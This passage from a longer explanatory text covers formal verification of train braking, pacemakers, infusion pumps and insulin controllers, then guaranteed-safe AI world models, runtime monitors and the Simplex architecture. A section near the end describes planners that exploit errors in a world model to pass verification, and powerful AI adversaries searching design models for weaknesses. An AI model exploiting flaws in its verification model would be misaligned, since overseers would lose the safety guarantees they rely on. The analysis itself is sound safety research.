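In a simulation, a loaded freight train of about 75 cars approached the end of its authority at 60 mph through a shallow dip. The regulator's existing algorithm stopped it 2,021 feet (616 metres) short, while the target is at most 1,000 feet. Without its safety margin, the same algorithm let the train run 9 feet past the end. The verified controller stopped it 332 feet (101 metres) short. Stopping closer to the limit lets trains follow each other more closely, so in this case the more detailed model also made the railway more efficient.

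The simulation uses the same equations as the proof, so it cannot reveal an error in them. The regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, accepts laboratory models of braking in place of live tests only after someone has demonstrated that the models are accurate (*PTC Technical Bulletin PTC 14 03*, 2020).

The theorem also excludes some real trains, because it assumes that the locomotives can hold the train on the steepest downhill slope without the air brakes. Kabra and colleagues show that an underpowered train standing on a 3% slope can begin to roll and pass the end of its authority before the air brakes stop it. No braking rule can prevent this, so the train should not have started from there.

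Kabra (2023), in *Train Verification and Control Envelope Synthesis*, describes the case study as "human effort intensive" and explores ways to automate such work. *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023) calls the result a proof of concept. The proof uses exact real numbers, and Kabra and colleagues left it to future work to use VeriPhy to produce code that works with rounded numbers. The freight controller therefore has a proof about its trains' motion but not about its code, while the Line 14 software has a proof about its code but not about its trains' motion.

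## What was proved about pacemakers and infusion pumps?

The freight-train proof starts from Newton's laws, and a railway can measure a train's length and brakes before it leaves the yard. There are no exact equations for a patient's heart. Hearts differ between people and change with age, exercise and disease. Engineers who verify medical devices have mostly chosen to prove properties that hold whatever the body does. This gives strong results about a device's timing but little information about how the patient fares.

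### The timers in a pacemaker

A heartbeat begins with an electrical pulse in the atria, the two upper chambers. The atria contract and push blood into the ventricles, the two lower chambers. The signal pauses at a junction called the atrioventricular node while the ventricles fill, then makes them contract. Ageing or disease can make the pulses too infrequent or block them on the way, so the heart beats too slowly.

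A dual-chamber pacemaker has one wire in the right atrium and one in the right ventricle. Each wire can detect a beat or trigger one with a small electrical pulse. In the most common mode, the device runs five timers. Jiang, Pajic and colleagues modelled these timers in *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, using typical clinical settings and specifications published by the manufacturer Boston Scientific.

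| Timer | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rate interval | 1,000 ms | Longest time between two ventricular beats |
| Atrioventricular interval | 150 ms | Longest wait for the ventricles to follow the atria before the device paces them |
| Upper rate interval | 400 ms | Shortest time between a ventricular beat and the device's next pulse to the ventricles |
| Atrial refractory period | 100 ms | Time after a ventricular beat when atrial signals don't trigger pacing (the device misses those in the first 50 ms altogether) |
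| Ventricular refractory period | 150 ms | Time after a ventricular beat when the device ignores ventricular signals |

If the heart does not beat on its own after a ventricular beat, the device paces the atria 850 ms after that beat and the ventricles 150 ms later, so the heart beats 60 times a minute. If the atria beat on their own at 600 ms, the device paces the ventricles at 750 ms unless they have already beaten.

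### A heart that may do anything

Jiang and his co-authors modeled the timers as timed automata, which are machines with a finite number of states and some clocks. A timed automaton is a hybrid system in which the only continuous change is the passing of time. Because of this restriction, an algorithm can always decide whether the model reaches an unsafe state, which no algorithm can do for hybrid systems in general. The model checker UPPAAL does this by exploring every state, treating whole ranges of clock values together.

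The plant is a random heart model, in which the next natural beat may come at any time between a minimum and a maximum wait after the previous one. The atria and the ventricles are timed separately. With a minimum wait of zero and no maximum, the model can produce every sequence of signals that the device could receive, including many that no living heart would produce.

UPPAAL confirmed that the time between ventricular beats never exceeds 1,000 ms, and that the device never paces the ventricles within 400 ms of their last beat. The device therefore cannot drive the ventricles faster than 150 beats a minute, though it can't slow down a heart that races on its own. The random heart model excludes no behavior, so these results need no assumptions about how a heart works. The 2012 paper checked one group of settings and called it infeasible to check every group. A follow-up by Jiang, Pajic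 and colleagues, *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, counted 8,000 combinations that a doctor can program and checked them all.

However, the properties are about signals. The model counts each pulse from the device as a ventricular beat, so the minimum rate would hold in the model even if the patient's heart muscle had stopped responding to the pulses.

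### When the device and the heart drive each other

A pacemaker can obey both limits and still harm a healthy heart. Cardiologists already knew one way this happens, endless loop tachycardia (an abnormally fast heartbeat). It can start with an early extra beat of the ventricles, whose signal travels backwards to the atria. The device senses this as a natural atrial beat and paces the ventricles 150 ms later. The signal from that beat also travels backwards, and the loop repeats.

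If the backward trip takes 150 to 200 ms, the next pulse is due 300 to 350 ms after the last one. The upper rate interval delays it to 400 ms, so the heart beats 150 times a minute for as long as the loop lasts. The device follows its rules at every step. Testing it with prepared signals will not reveal the loop, which occurs only when the device's pulses affect the heart's next signal.

The random heart model is too crude to identify the loop, because when UPPAAL found a run at 150 beats a minute, the atria could have been beating that fast on their own. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a conduction path between the atria and the ventricles and stopped the atria from beating that fast by themselves. UPPAAL still found the fast run, and now only the loop could explain it.

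Boston Scientific's pacemakers have a remedy for the endless loop. When the device detects the pattern several times in a row at the upper rate limit, with a nearly constant delay, it ignores atrial signals once for 500 ms, which breaks the loop. UPPAAL found no endless loop in the model with this remedy, and both rate limits still held. But the real device compares each delay with one it measured earlier in the same patient, and UPPAAL cannot store old clock readings. The model uses a fixed range of 150 to 200 ms instead, so the proof does not cover how the remedy adapts to each patient.

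### From heart tissue to a random heart

The heart model with a conduction path is one of a series. The most detailed model consists of many small pieces of tissue, each of which can rest, fire and recover. Nobody could verify a device against it, because a real heart has too many pieces and their connections are unknown. Jiang and colleagues simplified it the way cardiologists do when they examine a heart with a few electrodes. They reduced the tissue to a network of points and paths, then to three points in a row with the atrioventricular node in the middle, then to two points and one path. Removing that path gives the random heart model.

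Each simpler heart model allows every behavior of the more detailed one before it, and possibly others. A safety property proved for the simple model therefore also holds for the detailed one, but a violation found in the simple model may be a false alarm. *Towards the Emulation of the Cardiac Conduction System for Pacemaker Testing* (2016) makes the same point about the abstract heart models of several other groups. Someone has to check each violation against a more detailed model, which Jiang and colleagues did by hand. They wrote out the proof for only one of the simplifying steps.

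They conclude that the verified properties carry over to the real heart. This is convincing for the two rate limits, because the random heart model already covers every possible signal. For the endless loop, the conclusion depends on whether the modeled conduction path behaves like real tissue.

### A safe device with a new feature

In some patients the atria beat too fast while the ventricles keep a normal rate, because the atrioventricular node blocks most of the signals. A pacemaker that makes the ventricles follow the atria bypasses this filter. Modern devices therefore monitor the atria and, if too many beats come less than 350 ms apart, switch to a mode that paces the ventricles independently. When Jiang and his co-authors added this feature to the verified model, they found two faults.

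One occurs when the device switches back and starts timing its pulses from the last atrial beat instead of the last ventricular beat. If an atrial beat triggers the switch shortly before the 1,000 ms deadline, the next pulse can come up to 150 ms late. This violates the minimum rate, which the original device met without the extra feature.

The other fault can prevent the switch altogether. Suppose the atria beat every 200 ms while the device paces the ventricles every 400 ms. If every other atrial beat falls within 50 ms of a ventricular pulse, the device misses those beats. The rest are 400 ms apart, which counts as slow, so it keeps pacing the ventricles at 150 beats a minute.

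These are faults in a model built from published descriptions, and the real pacemaker may not have them. The researchers had no access to its software. They suggest testing such cases by connecting a real pacemaker to a simulated heart running on a chip.

Jiang and colleagues describe a thesis by J. E. Wiggelinkhuizen, who had the firmware design of a Vitatron pacemaker. Verifying the design with a heart model failed at high heart rates because there were too many states to explore. Checking only part of the design was feasible and soon found a deadlock that was already known.

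Researchers disagree about how much detail a heart model needs. A group at Oxford modelled the voltage in the tissue as a continuous signal. Jiang and colleagues object that a pacemaker senses only the timing of the tissue's firing, so modelling the voltage adds a lot of complexity for little benefit. Implantable defibrillators also use the shape of the signal, so a timing model is less adequate for them. *Model Checking Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (2015) presents what it describes as the first hybrid model of the heart and such a device, and proves that a finite model can reproduce the hybrid model's behaviour exactly.

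In 2011, medical device certification still relied mainly on testing for verification, according to *Model-based Closed-loop Testing of Implantable Pacemakers* (Jiang, Pajic and Mangharam, 2011).

### Infusion pumps and their recalls

An infusion pump delivers a drug or nutrient into the body at a programmed rate. From 2005 to 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with these pumps. *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2010) reports more than 500 deaths among these events. Manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times in those years, and 14 of the recalls were in the most serious class, in which use of the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

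The reports do not show that the pump caused the harm in each case, and US hospitals and other care settings had over two million pumps in 2006. Even so, the FDA concluded in its *White Paper* (2010) that many of the problems came from poor design and engineering. In one, a software fault sometimes registered a single press of the zero key as two, turning a dose of 10 into 100. The agency had been responding case by case, and the same problems kept returning. In 2010 it launched an initiative in which it set stricter requirements for manufacturers and offered to analyze their code before review.

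The initiative also included the Generic Infusion Pump project, which gave manufacturers an open model and a set of safety requirements to adapt. The project began before the initiative, as FDA staff had already co-written Arney, Jetley and colleagues (2007), *Formal Methods Based Development of a PCA Infusion Pump Reference Model*. A patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump delivers pain medication at a steady rate, and the patient can press a button for an extra dose, called a bolus. Too much of an opioid can stop the patient's breathing.

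### Twenty requirements out of 97

Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011), in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, translated the FDA's model of a PCA pump by hand into timed automata with more than 50 states and 100 transitions. They then sorted the FDA's 97 safety requirements by whether a tool could check them.

| Type of requirement | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified in the model | 20 | The pump issues an alert if paused for more than t minutes |
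| Precise, but the model lacks the necessary detail | 23 | The pump recalculates the remaining drug at the start of every bolus |
| Not expressible in the logic, but checkable in the finished pump | 31 | Every log entry has a date and time |
| Too vague, or about the pump's surroundings | 23 | Interruptions at low flow rates "should be minimal" |

All 20 properties held, but some are weaker than the requirements they came from. One requirement is that the self-test at power-on must take no longer than t seconds. The model doesn't include the self-test's operations, so Kim and colleagues proved instead that the pump raises an alarm if the test takes longer. Another requires an alarm when the calculated volume in the drug reservoir falls to a set level. The model also omits the part of the pump that calculates the volume, so the proof shows only that the alarm follows once that part reports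 a low volume.

As with the random heart, the model's environment can send any input at any time, such as a button press or a hardware fault, so the proofs hold whatever the user does. They don't cover the amount of drug in a patient's blood, because the model doesn't include a patient.

A code generator turned the model into C. The researchers wrote additional code by hand to connect it to a clock, the buttons and the motor, and installed it all on a used commercial pump. They relied on testing for this part. A second computer sent sequences of inputs to the pump and compared the pump's states with the model's. For example, it paused an infusion, waited longer than the limit and checked that the pump entered the alarm state.

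### The reservoir that refilled itself

*From Requirements to Code* (Murugesan, Heimdahl and colleagues, 2014) describes a second, more ambitious version of the pump. Modelling the drug's flow exposed gaps in the requirements. One rule called for an alarm if the flow was more than X% above the prescribed rate for more than Y minutes. If Y is five, a pump could repeatedly run too fast for four minutes and return briefly to normal without ever triggering the alarm. The revised rules also limit the total time at an excessive rate and the volume delivered in any given period.

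The whole pump was too large to verify at once, so the team split it into components. Each component had a contract stating what it could assume about its inputs and what it had to guarantee. One tool proved that the contracts together imply the requirements for the whole pump, and another checked the components against their contracts.

An earlier study had modeled a very simple pump in a loop with a patient and a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. A separate safety device stopped the pump when the reading crossed a threshold. Murugesan and colleagues showed that their detailed pump model has the properties this study assumed, such as that an infusion cannot start until a caregiver has programmed and started it. They linked the two models with an informal argument, not a machine-checked proof.

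When the team ran the generated code on a real pump, the software occasionally indicated that someone had refilled the reservoir when nobody had. It stored the remaining volume as an eight-bit number, which holds values from 0 to 255, so subtracting from zero wrapped it around to the top of that range. No proof had failed, because this behaviour violated none of the safety requirements the team had verified. The verification tool could have checked for such errors, but the team had not used that function.

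Masci, Ayoub and colleagues (2013) verified a user interface for the generic pump in PVS and generated a working prototype from the same specification. They noted that the generic pump was not yet a real medical device. The FDA later said on its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* page that it had successfully carried out the initiative's three planned actions, but this is a judgment of its own work, not a count of injuries avoided.

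### A surgical robot

In 2013, Yanni Kouskoulas, David Renshaw, Platzer and Peter Kazanzides examined a control algorithm for a surgical robot. The surgeon and the robot move the tool together, and the robot pushes back as the tool approaches boundaries it must not cross. Using KeYmaeraD, a relative of KeYmaera, they proved that the algorithm was unsafe in general, because the tool could cross a boundary. They then designed a new algorithm and proved it safe for every possible input.

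The proof models the tool's motion as the plant and the patient only as a set of boundaries. This suits skull surgery because bone hardly changes shape during an operation. The proof assumes that the boundaries are in the right place, which depends on the scan and on how accurately the robot has located the patient's head.

### Insulin and simulated patients

Verifying closed-loop insulin delivery requires a model of the body. A sensor measures glucose, and a controller sets the rate of an insulin pump to keep blood glucose in a safe range. No rule about the pump's timing can ensure this, because the same dose affects people differently.

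In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua in place of animal trials for such controllers. Its 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) all follow the same differential equations for how the body handles meals and insulin, with different parameter values. Unlike the random heart, which covers every possible signal, these patients are a sample from a statistical model, so a controller that is safe for all of them could still harm a real patient. The early simulator also lacked changes in insulin sensitivity over a day, which a later version added.

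Engineers can search such models for failures automatically, a method called falsification. An optimizer varies meals, sensor errors and other conditions to bring the simulated glucose as close as possible to a dangerous level. Sriram Sankaranarayanan and others did this with the unmodified software of an overnight controller already in clinical trials. They found violations of the properties they were testing and used them to propose changes to the software. A failure may still exist even if falsification finds none.

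Reachability analysis can rule out failures within a model. In 2017 Xin Chen, Souradeep Dutta and Sankaranarayanan applied it to a simple controller that switches between preset insulin rates. Their model had up to nine state variables. They computed the reachable set for a 720-minute night, with a control decision every five minutes, and glucose stayed in the safe range throughout. The result applies to patients whose metabolism follows the model's equations with the parameters used. Finding out how many real patients fit that description requires clinical data.

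## Why do engineers trust a plant model, and can an AI world model earn the same trust?

Engineers who verify trains or insulin controllers need to know how well their plant models fit reality, but the train engineers have much better grounds for trusting theirs.

### What stands behind a good plant model

The train model in the ETCS proof rests on Newton's second law (acceleration equals force divided by mass). People have tested this law for more than three centuries, on objects from pendulums to planets, and know where it stops working. Near the speed of light, for example, relativity replaces it. For a train at 50 m/s, the relativistic correction is about one part in 70 trillion. The law therefore has a known operating domain, the range of conditions in which the model is claimed to be valid, and trains run well within it.

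Newton's law doesn't give the strength of the brakes, the weight of the train or the slope of the track. Engineers have to measure these, but there are only a few, and they can measure each one without risking a collision.

Engineers also know which errors are dangerous. Weaker brakes and steeper descents always lengthen the stopping distance, so a modeller can assume the weakest brakes and the steepest slope and cover every train with stronger brakes or a gentler slope. Platzer and Quesel did this for disturbances to the train's acceleration, which added 148 metres to the stopping distance in the example given earlier.

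Tyre friction is harder to model. Engineers usually start by assuming that a tyre's maximum grip is proportional to the weight on it. The ratio is roughly 0.8 on dry asphalt, 0.5 on wet asphalt and 0.1 on ice, but it also depends on the tread, the temperature, the speed and the depth of the water. No simple law covers all of this, so engineers fit curves to test results, and a curve for one tyre may be wrong for another. With the three typical values, a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) stops in about 25, 41 or 204 metres. Underestimating grip is still safe for stopping, because less grip always means a longer stop. But a controller that always allowed for ice would need 204 metres of clear road at that speed, which would make the car impractical. The engineer therefore has to exclude ice from the operating domain, which then requires a way to detect icy roads.

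Drug response is harder still to model. In a simple model, the body removes a fixed fraction of the drug every hour, but that fraction can differ severalfold between patients. The effect of a given concentration also varies, even within one person. Someone who has taken opioids for months may tolerate a dose that would stop another patient's breathing. Often there is also no safe direction in which to err. Too much insulin makes blood glucose dangerously low and too little lets it climb, so an assumption that guards against one danger increases the risk of the other.

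### Six levels of world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks kinds of world model by how much safety each would give if it could be built. One kind is a probabilistic causal model, which specifies which quantities influence which others and how likely each outcome is.

| Level | What represents the world | What people can check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the system's design | The system's behaviour in tests |
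| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | Its predictions |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have audited in full | Every part of the model |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | The proof that links the model to the laws |
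| 5 | Nothing, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | The proof alone |

Dalrymple and colleagues write that engineers who build a world model by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, would reach Level 4 or 5. This seems too generous, because nobody has derived a train's braking strength from the fundamental laws of physics. People measured it, and experts reviewed the measurements. By the paper's definitions, a model built this way is closer to Level 3, which suggests that railways did not need Level 4 to get useful proofs.

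The random heart model already came close to Level 5, but the resulting theorem was about the device's timing and not the patient. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a real system to mix levels, with a very high level for its sensors, for instance, and a lower one for its dealings with society.

### What makes an abstraction sound

A sound abstraction is a simplified model that allows every behaviour possible in the detailed model. Suppose a detailed model of a braking car tracks its position and speed, the temperature of each brake disc and the pressure in each tyre. A coarse model tracks only position and speed, and allows any deceleration of 5 m/s² or more. The coarse model is sound if, from every state of the detailed model, it allows the car's next position and speed. It would be unsound if hot brakes delivered only 4 m/s² in even one detailed state.

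Dalrymple and colleagues write the condition as

f # a ⪯ a # g

Here f moves the detailed model forward by one step, a translates a detailed state into the coarse states that describe it, and g moves the coarse model forward. The symbol # means "and then". So stepping in detail and then translating must give nothing that translating first and then taking a coarse step would rule out. (Both models in the paper are probabilistic, so the comparison also covers how likely each outcome is.)

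The simplified hearts had the same relation to the detailed ones, so safety proofs carry over in the same way here. At Level 4, however, the detailed model has to be fundamental physics. Dalrymple and colleagues expect an "immense computational complexity" and suggest reaching the coarse model through a chain of intermediate ones, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms and atoms as elementary particles.

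### Known laws and missing data

In August 2024, people argued at length about whether anyone could build such a chain. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules to use in proofs. He added that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions.

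Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper, replied in the comments that the rules are complete for this purpose. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. Carroll's claim covers energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Omohundro argued that each branch of engineering has a stack of models built on these laws, each justified by the one below, and that people are already translating the models into the language of proof assistants such as Lean.

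As another commenter pointed out, Carroll claims only that one level of physics is understood in one limited regime, and he doesn't deny that people need further approximations to predict anything larger. Even if he is right, his claim answers only the first half of Dickson's argument.

Dickson supports the other half with figures from biology. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made of about 2 billion atoms. He estimates that predicting exactly how a new virus affects a person would mean simulating a body of 36 trillion cells for years. Even if human cells were as simple as that one and the computing needed grew only in proportion to the number of cells and the time simulated, a single year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much. The amount of data is also a problem. A team at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes,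 which would come to 1.4 billion terabytes for the whole organ. Computers and scanners have improved since and will improve further, but the gap is too large for them to close soon.

Omohundro objected that simulation is only one way to prove something about a system. For example, a weight on a spring conserves its total energy, which limits how far it can ever swing. He is right, and the proof about the three reacting chemicals also relied on a quantity that never changes. But nobody knows of such a quantity that would show a virus to be harmless.

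The commenters also disagreed about how firmly the layers of physics connect. One argued that the approximations are local, made differently for optical fibres than for friction, and that engineers overbuild to dampen whatever they can't model. This commenter also argued that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not work out how it freezes under high pressure. A physicist countered that each simplification loses accuracy in a known way. For decades the standard method for calculating a semiconductor's band gap, a property that governs how it conducts, gave values that were too small. Researchers reported them anyway, which is good evidence that they were not adjusting their calculations to match experiments. But they knew the values were too small because someone had measured the real ones.

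Omohundro proposes DNA synthesis machines that provably refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a governing body. He does not propose to predict which sequences are dangerous, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. The proof would have to cover the machine's hardware and cryptography, which people design and can make easy to verify. A committee would still judge which sequences are harmful. Verifying such a machine is much closer to what engineers achieved in rail than modelling the human body would be. It would also prove much less than that an AI system is safe.

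Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that cannot be deduced from physics alone. Someone has to infer those facts from data and observations, with cautious allowances for uncertainty. So for toxicity, a Level 4 model would still depend on the kind of evidence that supports models in medicine.

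### Modelling people as a set of possibilities

Many AI systems deal with people, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They note that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest instead a nondeterministic model, which gives each person a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for all of these behaviours.

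Engineers have used this approach throughout, for the vehicle in front of the car and for the heart in the pacemaker proof. Jobst Heitzig asked for something similar in his answer to Omohundro's *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024). He doubted that probabilities suit human behaviour or unique large-scale events, and found it more natural to plan for the worst case.

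The difficulty is choosing which reactions the model allows. Suppose an AI system sends emails on behalf of a company, and the specification says that nobody comes to harm as a result. If the model allows any reaction, some reader might respond to a harmless message by hurting someone, so only a system that sends nothing can pass. The modeller has to exclude some reactions to prove anything useful, but the proof doesn't show that real people won't react in those ways. Cleaveland and colleagues had to make the same kind of choice when they limited how sharply the intruding aircraft could accelerate, but an aircraft's acceleration has physical limits that engineers can look up.

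Other people's software raises a similar problem, even though software is exact. One commenter on Dickson's post imagined a program that sends an ordinary-looking series of requests to a database server on the internet and accidentally triggers an undiscovered bug. To rule this out, the world model would have to include the code of every system the program might contact.

### Learning the model from data

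Where people cannot write the model by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues propose learning it. In one version, a language model writes small probabilistic programs that describe the system, which people can read and audit. In another, a neural network estimates how probable each candidate theory is, given the data. The verifier could then check a plan against all the theories that remain plausible, rather than just one. This would help because many machine learning methods are known to be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations.

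The mathematical support for the estimates is mostly asymptotic, meaning they approach the correct probabilities as computing power grows, but a user cannot tell from this how far off they are today. It also does not help if the true explanation is missing from the candidates, because the probabilities are then spread over theories that are all wrong.

Recent verification work supports learned controllers more than learned world models. In the 2026 example of a network that steers a car in wind, people specified how the wind and the car behave, and Ishii simplified his vehicle model by hand. These results show that a proof can include a learned component when a person has written the plant model, but replacing that model with one learned from data remains a proposal.

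### A bound on the model's errors

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that guaranteed-safe AI has not solved the safety problem, only "moved it around a bit". Someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world, and he would rather they spent the time working out directly which threats to worry about.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that every strategy for making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, because people can test an assumption only after someone has stated it. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. But people may not be able to audit a model that works inside an AI system, and the guarantee requires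 an audit.

Their most concrete reply is that the verifier can take the model's unreliability into account. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε (the Greek letter epsilon) at each step. Then the real system should meet the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model is right 99.9% of the time (ε = 0.001), this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, over 1,000 steps. A controller that decides ten times a second, like the one in the car, takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes.

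| Chance of a model error per step | 10 steps (1 second) | 1,000 steps (100 seconds) | 36,000 steps (1 hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 37% | Practically 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 70% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.6% |

These figures are lower bounds, because a system can stay safe even when its model is wrong, as the real bouncing ball does. The 37% therefore does not mean that the system fails 63% of the time.

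The formula also requires ε to be the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε is only the average error rate for each step, each of the 1,000 steps could go wrong in a different 0.1% of runs, and every run would contain an error. The guarantee would then be 1 − nε, which is zero here.

Engineers have to estimate ε, and one way is by testing. For 95% confidence that a model is wrong at most once in 100,000 steps, they need about 300,000 independent test steps without an error. This is practical for many systems, but the result is valid only if the test steps resemble the ones the system will meet in service. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same criticism of testing AI systems. Their example is a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely, whose record may stop being a guide if other drivers begin to behave more aggressively around it.

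### When a planner searches the model

The error rate can also change because of what the AI system does. Suppose a planner uses the world model to rate a million possible plans and choose among them. The model is wrong about only 0.1% of them, but those 1,000 plans are dangerous and it rates them all as excellent. Ten other plans really are excellent. If the planner picks one of the 1,010 top-rated plans at random, it picks a dangerous one 99% of the time.

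Because the planner looks for high ratings, it can select ones that are high by mistake, even without any intent to deceive. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Reinforcement learning researchers call a version of it model exploitation, in which a system learns behavior that works very well in a flawed simulator but badly outside it.

The verifier removes every plan that is unsafe in the model, but not plans that are safe in the model and unsafe in reality. A search for performance can favor those plans. For example, if the model of a road overestimates the grip on one bend in a thousand, the fastest route that passes verification is likely to use that bend.

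A better planner makes this worse because it compares more plans. For the same reason, a model's long record of success with human designers is weak evidence that it will remain accurate under a planner's search. Omohundro pointed to the world's five million bridges, which engineers build with confidence because they have precise rules and know where those rules apply. A commenter replied that the rules work for people who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could search for a design that follows every rule and still collapses.

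Omohundro largely agrees. He writes that weak models are often good enough against a typical human adversary, but that powerful AI adversaries will look for weaknesses in the design model and exploit them. His example is Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. Programmers treat memory as a grid of cells that keep their values until a program changes them, and in ordinary use this model is almost perfect. But a program that repeatedly reads certain cells can flip bits in neighbouring ones, and attackers have used this to extract cryptographic keys. Omohundro concludes that designers need a formal model of the underlying electrical effects. Such a model would close this gap but could have others.

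The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ still applies with a capable planner if ε holds for every state and action the planner could choose, not just on average. Testing alone can't establish that condition, because there are too many combinations to try. The train model comes close to meeting it because Newton's law applies whatever the controller does, and the lower limit on braking strength covers every permitted slope and load. But the controller can still change the plant, since braking hard for long enough heats the brakes and weakens them.

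A learned model of markets or people has no such law behind it. Its developers could instead restrict the planner to situations where they have tested the model. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for part of this by writing that a world model should represent its own domain of applicability and that people should be able to audit it or monitor it while the system runs. They also expect powerful AI to create situations nobody has seen before, so a system could leave the tested range through its own actions, and a runtime monitor would have to detect this in time.

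## How is a running system checked against its verified model?

A runtime monitor compares measurements from a running system with what its verified model allows. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method in KeYmaera X that derives this check from the model itself, together with a proof that a run that passes the check is safe. If engineers wrote the check by hand, they would need some other reason to believe that it checks enough.

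Monitoring the safety property directly would be simpler, but it detects a failure only once it has happened. A car that only checks whether it has passed the barrier would raise the alarm too late to avoid a crash. Such monitoring may be enough for ordinary software, which can stop when the property fails and let other code deal with the problem. But a physical system cannot turn back time and try something else, as Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*.

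### Turning a model into a test

Take one round of the car's loop, in which the controller decides and the car moves. Let x and v be the measured position and speed before the round, and x⁺ and v⁺ the measurements after it. ModelPlex starts from a dL formula:

⟨round⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ v = v⁺)

The formula is true if the model has at least one run that leads from the old measurements to the new ones. The prover removes the program from the formula step by step, as it does in a safety proof, until only arithmetic is left. This happens before the car drives, so the onboard computer only has to put its measurements into the finished formula.

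The safety proof shows that every run of a round preserves the loop invariant. So if the old state satisfies the invariant, and the model has a run from the old state to the new one, the new state satisfies it too. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a case study on self-driving cars, describes this as the new state inheriting the safety proof. The same argument applies to each later round as long as the test keeps passing.

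The car's test uses the controller monitor to check the decision and the plant monitor to check how the car responded. Here a is the chosen acceleration, t⁺ is the time the round took, and χ is the condition from the hand proof for accelerating.

| Monitor | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Controller | a = −b, or a = A and χ is true |
| Plant | t⁺ is between 0 and ε, v⁺ = v + at⁺, v⁺ ≥ 0, and x⁺ = x + vt⁺ + at⁺²/2 |

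The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the engine or the brakes. If the software commands the car to accelerate while travelling at 20 m/s with 30 metres to go, the monitor blocks the command and the car brakes instead. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the invariant still holds after this replacement, because the bad command never has a physical effect. The proof does not depend on how the software computed the command, so the software can be unverified.

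No real car would pass the plant monitor as written, because no brakes deliver exactly 5 m/s². The engineer must therefore start from the more general model, which allows any deceleration of b or more. The speed test during braking then becomes v⁺ ≤ v − bt⁺. A car that slows at 5.3 m/s² passes, and one that slows at 4 m/s² fails.

The monitor also has no data about what happens between measurements. Mitsch and Platzer's guarantee that the fallback keeps the system safe therefore holds only if the real system's deviation from the model has a known limit. Without one, the monitor still detects deviations when it takes a measurement, but the fallback is only a "best-effort" response.

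### An untrusted controller with a simple backup

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, provides a fallback for when a controller makes a bad decision. It has two controllers and a verified decision module. The high-performance controller normally runs the system and may be too complicated to verify. The safety controller is simple and verified, and might do no more than brake. The decision module switches to the safety controller when the high-performance controller is about to make the system unsafe. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module also switches back once the system is safe and stable.

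The module must switch while the safety controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy all the safety constraints, from recoverable states, which are admissible states from which the safety controller can keep the system recoverable forever. A car one metre from the barrier at 20 m/s is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one. The car's recoverable states are those with v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which is also the loop invariant. The module must switch before the car leaves this set, so designers usually subtract a margin for how far the state can move in one time step. The test χ includes this margin.

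Platzer notes that ModelPlex monitors can act as the switch in a Simplex arrangement, but that they also check whether the plant's behavior still matches the model. A decision module that checks only the commands would miss the fault in the car with weak brakes, because the car's controller gives the right command.

Some systems need a fallback other than braking. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

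In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove the need for a verified backup controller. They check safety while the system runs instead of proving the backup safe in advance, so the backup can be a controller that nobody knows how to verify. They prove that this design is safe and test it on simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, where neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands but the aircraft never collided.

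### The car with weak brakes

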